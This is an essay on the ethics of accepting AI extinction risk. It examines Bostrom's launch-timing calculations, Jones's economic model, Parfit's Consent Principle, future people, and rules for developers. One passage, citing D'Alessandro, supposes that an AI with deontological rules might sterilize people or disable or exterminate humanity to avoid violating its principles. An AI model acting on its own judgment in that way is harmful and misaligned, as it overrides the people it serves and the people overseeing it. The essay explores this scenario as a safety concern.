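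In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak proposes that when we take a risk on someone's behalf without knowing how she feels about risk, we should assume that she is as cautious as it is reasonable to be. A company that followed this rule would not drug the water if the risk were above 4%, although on Parfit's view the residents could rationally consent to a risk almost three times as high.

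## When AI's benefits would outweigh extinction risk for people alive today

The drug in the town's water supply offers each resident five extra years of life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has warned since the early 2000s that AI could cause human extinction, thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might offer people alive today more than a thousand extra years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he uses this estimate to argue that even a high risk of being killed by AI is often worth accepting.

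Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, where other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die during surgery, but if she refuses it she will probably die within months. Humanity has no safe option either, since about 170,000 people die every day and most of us will be dead within a few decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. This is a fair point, but the surgery analogy makes the choice look more urgent than it is for most people, because the patient has only months to live and the average person has about forty years.

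Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective would also count people who may or may not come to exist, but he leaves that for future work. He adds that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody fully controls when superintelligence will arrive, and a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military programs or less cautious countries. His conclusions are therefore about which arrival date would be best for people alive today if somebody could choose it.

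### Where the 97% threshold comes from

Bostrom begins by comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. People now alive have about forty years left on average. Suppose that superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. They would then live for another 1,400 years on average, since 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400. If the launch kills everyone at once with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

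(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is much lower if superintelligence does less for our health. If people could expect sixty years after a successful launch instead of 1,400, *x* would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the threshold would rise to 66.7% for sixty years and 98.6% for 1,400.

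Even 33% is far above the 5% median in the survey of AI researchers. So if people alive today cared only about their life expectancy, and had to choose between launching now and never launching, most published estimates of the risk would be low enough to justify launching.

### How long it is worth waiting

A developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting reduces the risk from AI, but some people die in the meantime who might have lived for centuries. Bostrom writes *m*₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* for the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

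(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Another month of research saves more expected years of life than the deaths during that month take away, but only above this level.

Suppose that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The formula then shows that it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months, and if it starts at 50%, about nine years. If it starts at 5%, the best choice is to launch at once. Faster research lowers the launch threshold. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold is 3.4%, and the best delay from a 20% risk is 2.6 years. Very slow research also favors an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. The delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are mostly under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

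These delays seem too short, because a death rate of 2.5% is too high for the next few years. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of eight billion. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people with an average of forty years left are equally likely to die in any year, but most of them will die when they are old. With a starting risk of 20%, and research removing 10% of the risk each year, using 0.8% in his formula raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, since people now alive will die at higher rates as they age. But clearly fewer people would die during a delay of a few years than he assumes.

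In his more complicated models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then pausing before release. In one scenario, research cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year, and 5% after that. The best pause is then about four months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20%. He also models safety tests, and finds that launching early if the system passes and waiting if it keeps failing is better for people than any fixed launch date. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

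### How much a very long life is worth

The 97% threshold treats 1,400 years as exactly thirty-five times as good as forty. There are at least two reasons to doubt this.

Some people value benefits less the later they come. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the formulas in Bostrom's appendix imply that the highest extinction risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. The best delays also get longer. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes only 1% of it each year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. It changes back to launching immediately if life after the launch would be twice as good. But on Parfit's view, simply preferring to have good things sooner wouldn't give anyone a reason to refuse the gamble.

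Extra years may also be worth less the more of them we already have. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. To allow for this, he raises the number of quality-adjusted, discounted years to the power of 0.74, a typical figure in health economics. This lengthens some of the delays, but he concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results.

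That conclusion depends on the curve he chose. On a power curve, the value of a life grows without limit as the life gets longer. Suppose instead, as our own illustration, that the value of *L* more years is 1 − e^(−*L*/40). Forty years are then worth 0.63, and 1,400 years are worth almost exactly 1, the maximum. An immediate launch is better than none only if 1 − *x* is more than 0.63, so the threshold falls from 97% to about 37%. If the value is 1 − e^(−*L*/10), forty years are worth 0.98, and the threshold is about 2%.

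The table shows the highest risk of immediate death that someone with forty years left should accept on each curve, without any discounting.

| Value of *L* more years | To have 80 years instead | To have 1,400 years instead |
|---|---|---|
| *L* (every year counts equally) | 50% | 97% |
| *L*^0.74 (Bostrom's power) | 40% | 93% |
| 1 − e^(−*L*/40) | 27% | 37% |
| 1 − e^(−*L*/10) | 2% | 2% |

Bostrom's power curve and the *L*/40 curve yield fairly similar results for doubling one's remaining years, which most of us can more or less imagine, but completely different results for 1,400 years. Studies of how people value ordinary lifespans are therefore little help in choosing between the curves here. Bostrom also checked his results against a curve with an upper limit, but it rises much more gradually, as if we divided *L* by 250 rather than 40. On that curve the threshold would still be about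 85%.

Bostrom also argues against the view that a life is full after about seventy years. He suspects that people who hold it are thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, very old people value their lives highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence against the steepest curve in the table, on which anything after the next forty years is nearly worthless. It is weaker evidence against the *L*/40 curve, because someone can care a great deal about next year without caring much about the year 3000.

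### When the benefit is money

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones found that the answer also depends heavily on the kind of benefit AI brings. He imagines an AI that raises the growth of consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year, but first exposes everyone to a one-time risk of extinction. He asks how high that risk could be before a social planner should refuse.

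The highest acceptable risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich she is. If it is 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are already quite close to it. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for each coefficient.

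| What AI brings | Coefficient just above 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. But if AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the planner should accept a risk of more than one in four. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", because one adds years of life and the other takes them away.

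*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports the results about money with a later model, in which extinction risk grows with consumption instead of coming all at once. When the coefficient is above 1, the planner again tolerates very little risk, no matter how much AI speeds up growth.

A developer who cites economic growth therefore has a much weaker case than one who can credibly promise longer lives. But Jones assumes that each addition to consumption is worth less than the last, while extra years of life keep their value apart from a discount for time. If extra years also lose value quickly, as on the steeper of our two curves, his high figures for acceptable risk would fall too. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He admits that many people would disagree, and counting extinction as worse could lower the acceptable risks.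 His figures aren't strictly comparable with Bostrom's, because Jones's planner counts people who have not been born yet.

### Who gains most from an early launch

According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier AI launch than those who are comfortable and secure. Old people may not live to see a later launch, and people whose lives are hard lose less if they die and gain more if the launch succeeds.

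If every year counts equally, age makes little difference to whether an immediate launch is better than none. The highest extinction risk at which launching is better is 99.7% for a man with four years left and 95% for a child with seventy. On the *L*/40 curve, these thresholds fall to about 90% for the man and 17% for the child, so a launch with a 30% risk would be a very good gamble for him but a bad one for her.

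Bostrom argues that although people in poor countries are younger on average, this doesn't mean they would prefer a later launch, because they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. He adds that this gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth. Jones argues that poor people should also be more willing to gamble for higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

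All this assumes that the benefits will reach people alive today. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than everyone else, but he leaves this aside. If the treatments were expensive, poor people would bear the same risk of extinction as the rich for a much smaller gain, and might have more reason than anyone to object.

Bostrom concludes that the best launch date is probably earlier if we give extra weight to people who are worse off, as Parfit did. On Parfit's ranking of outcomes, the interests of the old and the sick would therefore give everyone some impartial reason to favor an earlier date. People's concern for their families probably matters less. A grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want to launch sooner for hers, and Bostrom expects these effects to roughly cancel out.

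### Why a launch can pass even if some people lose

If we apply the Consent Principle to AI, a launch can pass even though it is a bad gamble for some people.

Suppose launching an AI system would take four expected years from one healthy young woman and give ten expected years to each of the eight billion other people. The others would gain 80 billion years in total. If she gives strangers only one-millionth of the weight she gives herself, their gains count as 80,000 years, compared with her loss of four. She could therefore rationally consent, though she might also have sufficient reason to refuse.

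This makes the principle very permissive about risks that everyone shares, because nobody can lose more than the rest of her life. If the woman were certain to lose eighty years of life, other people's gains would outweigh her loss once they totalled more than 80 million years, or about four days each. It is doubtful that she could rationally die to give everyone else four more days, as it was that a woman could rationally die to give half a million people an extra hour. But the gains in Bostrom's model are years or centuries, so this doubt matters little here. If we count only people alive now, a launch that greatly increases their total expected years of life will almost certainly satisfy the principle, even if many of the young and healthy would be better off without it.

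### A launch that fails

The principle does rule out some launches. Suppose a company can either launch a system today, with a 10% risk of killing everyone, or spend a year making it safer and launch it with a 5% risk. Bostrom's other assumptions stay the same, including the 2.5% yearly death rate.

If the company launches today, each person can expect 0.90 × 1,400 = 1,260 more years. If it waits a year, each person has a 97.5% chance of surviving that year and then a 95% chance of surviving the launch, so she can expect 0.975 × 0.95 × 1,400, or about 1,297 more years, not counting the year of waiting. Most people therefore have a strong personal reason to prefer the later launch, and an impartial reason too, since waiting is better for nearly everyone else. Because they have no reason to prefer launching today, they could not rationally consent to it, and the Consent Principle forbids it.

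This result doesn't depend on how we value very long lives, because the benefit is the same on either date and people are more likely to live to enjoy it if the company waits (92.6% compared with 90%).

The few people whose chance of dying within the year is above about 5% would do better if the company launched today. A man with a 50% chance could expect 1,260 years from an immediate launch and only 665 from a later one. But he could rationally agree to wait, because the others would gain about 37 years each, or nearly 300 billion in total. Even if he gave their years one-millionth the weight of his own, their gain would count for almost 300,000 years, against the 595 he would lose. So of the two options, only waiting passes the test.

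An act consequentialist would reach the same verdict for the same reason, which is that waiting has the higher expected value. The company can't justify launching today by pointing to the expected benefits, because they make launching today better than never launching, but not better than waiting. In this case the principle protects people from a reckless developer, but no more than a competent calculation of expected value would.

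Choices like this one may be realistic. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows its original development schedule, with each step at most a year late. He takes his starting figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the model, the delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

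The catastrophe Gan considers is a permanent loss of human control, which might not kill everyone. If it did kill everyone, delaying the launch by a year would raise a typical person's chance of living to receive the benefits from 25% to about 90%, using Bostrom's death rate. But Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is much less productive than he assumes, reaching the same level of safety could take years. If a rival would launch today anyway, the company could not give people the safer launch by delaying only its own.

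### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it striking that Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasized the far future, now counts only people alive today. He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a more modest one when challenged. In Häggström's view, readers will conclude that we should rush to build superintelligence, and if anyone objects, Bostrom can say he was only working out what the person-affecting perspective implies. Häggström also complains that Bostrom's paper omits consent.

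A commenter on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in this way, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. But he said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth. He argued that it might be one part of a better view, and that it is useful to know what each part implies. This is a good defense of doing the calculations, but a less convincing one of how he presents them, since the paper says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy.

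Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. The forum's critics added that people want their children to be happy, want the world to continue and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help people understand the world, and that wanting the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction.

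Häggström's guess about what the average person would say doesn't settle whether that person could rationally accept a high risk. But the things the critics list do seem to give people reasons against the gamble, as the islanders had reason to want others to finish their work. These reasons apply however long people might live if the gamble succeeded. Bostrom leaves them out, so his thresholds are probably too high even for people alive today.

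Other critics pointed out that AI might do something worse than kill us, such as leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. If a failed launch gave everyone 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the highest acceptable chance of failure would fall from 97% to about 49%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If some people would survive and live reasonably well, the acceptable chance of misalignment would be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction.

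Some critics also asked why Bostrom gives no probability that medicine will greatly extend our lives without superintelligence. He accepts that if it did, people would lose less by waiting, which would weaken the case for hurrying. In the scenario with an early burst of safety research, he considers death rates falling to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. If the initial risk is 50%, the best pause then rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost fifteen years if people discount the future by only 1.5% a year.

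The most troubling objection concerns the 97% figure itself. Bostrom says in a footnote that we can take the probability of doom to be the expected fraction of people who die. A critic on the forum pointed out what this implies about a lottery that would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% more than a thousand years of life. In the simple model, the lottery is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet almost anyone would find it horrifying.

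Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It ignores diminishing returns and the distribution of benefits, so he built the other models to include them. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are equally good. The lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, which some egalitarians would object to.

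The distinction between killing and allowing progress may help a government that decides not to ban AI, but it helps the company that launches the system much less. The critic also argued that the lottery, though horrible, would be better than the gamble, because the 3% who survived could have children and humanity would continue. This makes no difference if we count only the years that people alive today would live.

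## How counting future people changes the verdict

Bostrom's calculations leave out everyone who has not been born yet, but Parfit's formula includes them. When Parfit asks which principles everyone could rationally choose, "everyone" means "all rational beings, both now and in the future".

Parfit's test is hard to apply to extinction, because the choice determines which future rational beings will exist. If launching an AI system kills everyone, no future people will exist to object. If the launch succeeds, a great many may exist, but most of them only because of the launch. So although the test counts the consent of future people, it is unclear what grounds any of them could have for objecting to a launch.

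### Clare's child

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines a woman, Clare, who is deciding when to have a child. Any child she conceives now will have a disease that does no harm until it kills him at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a child who lives to eighty.

Most of us think that Clare should wait to have a child. But if she doesn't, her choice is not worse for the child she has. His life is well worth living, and if she had waited, she would have conceived somebody else and he would never have existed. Parfit calls this the Non-Identity Problem. An act can seem wrong because of how future people will fare, even though it is worse for none of them.

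AI raises the same problem on a larger scale. A powerful new technology would change where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive, so an early launch and a late one would lead to entirely different populations after a few generations. Suppose people in 2200 have far less freedom after an early launch than other people would have had after a late one. As long as their lives are worth living, they can't say the early launch was worse for them, so it seems they could rationally consent to it.

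Extinction is an even harder case than Clare's. She will have one child whatever she does, and we can at least say that she should have the one with the better life. If everyone dies, nobody takes the place of the people who would have lived, so we have to ask whether it is better for more people to exist.

### A thousand years of life and no children

Parfit submitted *Future People* to a journal on January 1, 2017 and died the next morning, leaving it unfinished. The paper opens with a case that resembles Bostrom's model. In it, we discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die.

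Some philosophers would see nothing wrong with this. They accept narrow person-affecting principles, on which an outcome can be worse, or an act wrong, only if it is worse for someone. Parfit thinks these principles are deeply mistaken. He thinks it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy. He adds that it would be similarly wrong to "increase or ignore existential risks to the future of humanity".

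Parfit once tried to explain such judgments with impersonal principles, which don't refer to what is good or bad for anyone, but he came to think this was a mistake. Following Jeff McMahan, he claims that a person who is brought into existence with a life worth living receives an existential benefit. On his Wide Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have benefited whoever existed instead. Clare's early child gets forty years of life, while her later child would have got eighty. Similarly, the thousand-year lives are much less good for us than humanity's survival would be for the very many people who would come after us.

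The obvious objection is that something benefits us only if we would have been worse off without it, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. Parfit answers with the case of Sam, who will either live fifty years of suffering or never exist. Causing Sam to exist would clearly be bad for him, even though he wouldn't have been better off if he had never existed. If existence can harm Sam, it is hard to see why a happy existence couldn't benefit someone.

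Parfit also argues that it is a mistake to compare outcomes only by how they affect people who would exist in both. Suppose that in one outcome Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50, and in a second Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25. Only Kate exists in both, and she lives ten years longer in the second, so the second counts as better. In a third outcome, Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10. Only Ruth exists in both the second and the third, and she gains five years, so the third counts as better than the second. By this reasoning, each step is an improvement, even though the total years of life fall from 120 to 40.

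These are good arguments against the narrow principles, but someone could accept them and still resist Parfit's view of extinction. She could say that a good life benefits the person who gets it, but that we wrong nobody by failing to provide it, since the person who would have lived it never exists. Parfit agrees that this objection has force, and that avoiding giving people reasons to complain may matter more than giving them reasons to be grateful, but he thinks the difference is only one of degree. If so, we need to know how large it would have to be to change the verdict on AI.

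### What one percentage point is worth

Bostrom once estimated that Earth could support 10^16 more human lives, if a billion people at a time lived here for a billion years, each for about a century. If a delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it adds 0.01 × 10^16, or 10^14, expected lives, which is over 12,000 times the number of people now alive.

Suppose a company could launch a system today with a 5% risk of killing everyone, and safety research could lower the risk to 4%. We don't know whether the research would take ten years or a century. For the table, we assume, as Bostrom does in his 2026 model, that people who survive a successful launch live another 1,400 years on average. We use the current death rate of about 0.8% a year for the ten-year wait, and assume that nobody alive today would survive the century-long wait.

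| | Launch today | Wait ten years | Wait a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction from the launch | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Average years left for people alive today | 1,330 | 1,250 | 40 |
| Expected future lives | 9.5 × 10^15 | 9.6 × 10^15 | 9.6 × 10^15 |

If we count only people alive today, launching at once is better than any of the delays, but if we also count future people, it is better to wait, even for a century.

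The second verdict holds even if we count possible people for less than existing people. With the ten-year wait, people alive today lose about 80 years each, or 640 billion years in all, but the wait adds 10^14 lives of a century each, or 10^16 years. Waiting is therefore better unless a year of a possible person's life counts for less than about 1/15,000 of a year of ours. For the century-long wait, the threshold is about 1/1,000. Someone who thinks existential benefits matter only a tenth or a hundredth as much as other benefits should still favor waiting.

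The result depends more on what else might kill us while we wait. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, and that a successful launch would end these dangers. Waiting ten years would then add about one percentage point of risk, which would cancel the gain from safety research. Waiting a century would add almost ten points, and launching today would be much better for future people as well. So a developer can also appeal to future generations, but only by showing that delay endangers them more than the launch does.

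### When a launch and a delay both pass

In the lectures, Parfit claims that everyone could rationally consent to whatever would make things go best. If he is right, the Consent Principle never forbids the best act. So if waiting is best, even the people who lose most from waiting must have sufficient reason to accept it.

Suppose a woman has a disease that will kill her within a year, but she would live another forty years if the company launched today and its system cured her. If she gives each future person only one-millionth of the weight she gives herself, the 10^14 expected lives that the delay adds count for as much as 100 million lives like her own, so she could rationally consent to the delay. She could still consent if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by only one in a billion, because the added lives would then count for as much as ten lives like hers.

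Most of these strangers may never exist, so the calculation depends on Parfit's claim that existence is a benefit, or on some other reason to want humanity to continue.

It is less clear whether she could also consent to the launch. She has a strong personal reason to, but the impartial reasons against it may be stronger. If she adds up the reasons that future people give her, she could prefer the launch only by giving each of them less than a hundred-trillionth of the weight she gives herself. She might reply that these reasons don't add up without limit, and that wanting to live isn't irrational, however many people might exist later. Parfit leaves room for this reply, since he allows that Blue could perhaps rationally save herself and her family.

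If that is right, the Consent Principle permits both the launch and a century's delay. Everyone alive today faces roughly the same choice as the sick woman. The launch offers each of them more than a thousand extra years of life, while the delay is better for humanity as a whole, so each could rationally consent to either.

The ten-year wait is different, because some people would gain by it. A healthy child is almost certain to live through the ten years, and she can expect about 1,354 more years if the company waits and 1,330 if it launches today. If only people alive today mattered, she could still consent to the launch for the sake of everyone it would help. But once future people count, the impartial reasons favor waiting, and so do her own interests. Unless she has some other reason to want an early launch, such as a dying parent, she could not rationally consent to it. So a launch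 that passed the Consent Principle when only living people counted may fail when future people count too.

### Which outcome is best

Where both acts pass, the Consent Principle can't help us choose. We then turn to the Kantian Contractualist Formula and ask which principle about such launches everyone could choose. Parfit argues that this will be the optimific one, provided the formula meets its uniqueness condition. We can't tell which principle is optimific without knowing which outcomes are best, and that depends on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

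Parfit proposes a Wide Dual Principle, on which an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. He rejects simply adding up everyone's well-being because that would lead to what he calls the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough number of people with lives barely worth living would be better than many people with very good lives. He thinks it would be better for a million people to live at a well-being level of 1,000 than for a hundred billion to live at level 1, although the second total is a hundred times larger.

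This principle probably doesn't favor an early launch, even though people alive today would then have such long lives. The people who would die while waiting are a tiny fraction of the 10^16 who might ever live, so their losses would hardly change how well people fare on average, and the total would be larger if humanity were more likely to survive. The principle could make a difference if life after a successful launch would be barely worth living, because the 10^14 extra lives would then count for much less.

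Parfit also allows that we may sometimes favor people who already exist. Suppose Jack is seventy and about to die. We could give him one more year, or enable the next person born to live to eighty rather than sixty. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that we should help Jack, even though the other outcome would be better. A developer could make the same argument for helping patients who need a cure now.

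The view that we should favor the living is a belief about how to act, and Parfit's choosers have to set such beliefs aside. They would have to ask how things would go if everyone accepted a principle of favoring the living. Parfit's own warning suggests things might go badly. If each generation prefers smaller benefits for itself to larger ones for its successors, life could keep getting worse until people have together wrecked the Earth.

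### Whether people who never exist have claims

Almost everyone agrees that it would be terrible for AI to kill us all, but philosophers disagree about why. Some think it would be bad only because of the suffering and the eight billion early deaths. On this view, it would not be bad if humanity ended because everyone freely decided to have no children. Others think the greater loss would come afterwards, because nobody would live the happy lives that could have followed, because science, music and friendship would end, or because the universe might no longer contain anyone who could act for moral reasons. A few pessimists think an empty world would be better than ours, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

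Many contractualists belong to the first group. The political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in the Oxford thesis *What we owe to future people* that Scanlon's contractualism can include future people and avoids the Non-Identity Problem. But Finneron-Burns does not extend this protection to people who never come to exist. Finneron-Burns thinks contractualism lets us object to extinction because it would make existing people suffer or die, or because it would involve psychological trauma, but not because it would prevent millions of births.

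Johann Frick, who defended the ex ante view of risk, reached a similar conclusion. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply that Frick and Finneron-Burns both assume that nonexistence can't harm merely possible people, and therefore that such people have no claim to be brought into existence. Drawing on Parfit's work, they argue that contractualism itself doesn't rule out such claims.

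This dispute matters a great deal if the launch is a good gamble for everyone alive. A contractualist who judges risks ex ante and thinks possible people have no claims may then find that nobody can object to a 5% risk of extinction. She would condemn the same launch if it were a bad gamble for some living people and they had a strong enough complaint. It wouldn't matter to her in either case that humanity might otherwise have lasted for a billion years.

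Parfit's formula doesn't depend on whether possible people have claims of their own. His choosers may appeal to impartial reasons as well as to their own complaints, so people alive today can choose a principle for the sake of those who might live later. This makes Parfit's version better suited to questions about extinction, but only if he is right that we have impartial reasons to want people with good lives to exist.

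### Being glad to exist is not the same as consenting

Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, accuse Parfit of misusing the idea of consent. In *On What Matters*, Parfit suggests that when people can't consent at the time, we should try to treat them only in ways that they would later endorse. In one example, a fourteen-year-old girl has a child she is too young to look after properly. The child is glad to be alive, so on Parfit's account he endorses what his mother did, and she hasn't wronged him.

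Hurley and Weinberg think this confuses being glad about an act with giving up one's right to complain of it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher James Woodward, an airline refuses to sell a Black woman a ticket because of her race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. She is alive only because the airline discriminated against her, but it still wronged her. In their view, Parfit makes this mistake because he allows only reasons that concern how good an outcome is for someone or overall, and leaves out people's claims on one another to be treated with respect, whether or not they end up better off.

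They are right about the airline. The point is harder to apply to Clare, because Parfit compares her with Sarah, who can only have children who will die at forty. Most of us think that Sarah may have a child. If Clare refuses to wait, she treats her child just as Sarah treats hers, so how she treats him can't be what is wrong with her choice. Parfit's objection is that by waiting she could have had a different child, who could have lived to eighty.

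Hurley and Weinberg could reply that a parent's alternatives matter, since they think negligence depends partly on whether someone could easily have done better for future people. This distinguishes Clare's case from Sarah's. But it implies that Clare's child can complain that his mother should have had a different child instead, which is odd, so Parfit's explanation seems better here.

On Hurley and Weinberg's view, if a company recklessly launched an AI and knowingly left later generations with a dangerous world, those people could say that it had wronged them, even if they would not have existed without the launch. But Hurley and Weinberg extend these claims only to people who have existed, do exist or will exist. If the launch killed everyone, the company would have wronged only the eight billion people it killed, because no one would be born afterwards.

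### When a consent rule favors having no future people

A strict requirement of consent can count against humanity's survival. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers what might happen if developers gave a powerful AI system deontological principles. Many deontologists think it wrong to impose serious harm on someone without her consent. Everyone who is born will suffer serious harms, and nobody can consent to being born. People who never exist presumably have no rights, so we violate nobody's rights by not having children. A system that followed this reasoning might conclude that we should stop having children.

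As D'Alessandro points out, the AI might not kill anyone, but instead persuade people to stop reproducing or sterilize them painlessly. But if it aimed to minimize the number of times it broke its own rules, it might decide to disable or exterminate humanity before people could use it to help create vast numbers of new people. The larger the possible future population, the stronger its reason to do this would be, whereas on Parfit's view a larger population strengthens the case for caution.

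D'Alessandro argues that contractualism might not be safer, even though few people would agree to a principle that required human extinction, because a system certain of its own premises might dismiss their objections as unreasonable.

Parfit's Consent Principle avoids this conclusion because a child whose life will be worth living could rationally consent to being born. Hurley and Weinberg criticize this feature of the principle because it lets the overall benefit to a person settle whether she could consent. They avoid the conclusion instead by denying that having a child ordinarily violates any claim of the child's. But they leave it to particular deontological theories to determine which births do violate such a claim, so a developer relying on their approach would also need one of those theories.

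## Which rule about extinction risk everyone could choose

If Parfit's argument works, the principle about launches that everyone could choose is the optimific one. Parfit never considered which principle that would be for AI, so any answer is a reconstruction. There are at least four candidates:

1. Each developer may launch a system when it judges that the expected value is positive.
2. Nobody may launch a system if the risk of extinction is above a fixed ceiling.
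3. Nobody may launch a system until outsiders have verified its safety and some collective body has authorized the launch.
4. Nobody may ever launch a system that could kill everyone.

### Letting each developer decide

The first rule is act consequentialism applied to launches. Parfit thought that we could not all rationally choose for everyone to accept act consequentialism, because the results would probably be worse. With AI, one explanation is that even if every developer tried to do the most good, the most optimistic one would decide for everybody whether to launch.

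Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The unilateralist's curse and the case for a principle of conformity*, consider people who all want only the common good, and who can each take a step that would greatly affect the others. If each acts on her own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) illustrates this with five people who could each release a dangerous technology. Even if four decide against it, the fifth can still release it.

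Suppose five developers could each launch the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 67%.

Suppose also that half of such systems are safe, and that each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous. Suppose too that launching a safe system adds 20 years to everyone's life, and launching a dangerous one takes away 40. A developer that judges a system safe is right 80% of the time, so based on its own judgment alone, it can expect a launch to add 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8 years to each person's life. The table shows what happens if all five developers follow the same rule.

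| Who must judge the system safe | Chance that a dangerous system is launched | Chance that a safe system is launched | Expected gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 67% | 99.97% | −3.4 years |
| At least three of the five | 6% | 94% | +8.3 years |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% | +3.3 years |
| Nobody may launch | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If any developer may launch, people are worse off than if nobody ever does, even though each developer that launches has evidence that its own launch has a positive expected value. If extinction is twice as bad as a safe launch is good, the best of these rules requires a majority in favor of launching. If extinction were more than about eleven times as bad, requiring all five developers to be in favor would be better.

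A very careful act consequentialist could avoid the mistake. She would notice that her launch makes a difference only if the other four hold back. If they hold back because they judge the system dangerous, the chance that it is safe is only 1.5%, even though her own tests suggest it is safe. But she has to know what the others think and trust their judgment as much as her own. Developers with money at stake may do neither, and the rule has to work for them too.

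The 67% figure is too high if developers tend to make the same mistakes, as they might when they use similar methods. If all five always agreed, the chance of a dangerous launch would be 20%. But a vote among them would then be useless, and only someone who tested the system differently could catch their mistakes.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post that defends unilateral action, points out that they concede the historical record does not support this principle. That is a good objection to conformity in general. It is much weaker for extinction, because people can usually recover from other mistakes, and because no historical record could include a mistake that killed everyone.

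### A ceiling on each release

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction we would accept from AI. His own is 2%. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, explains that Aaronson would not consider a risk below 2% enough reason to halt AI development, because many other things also threaten to destroy us and AI might save us from them.

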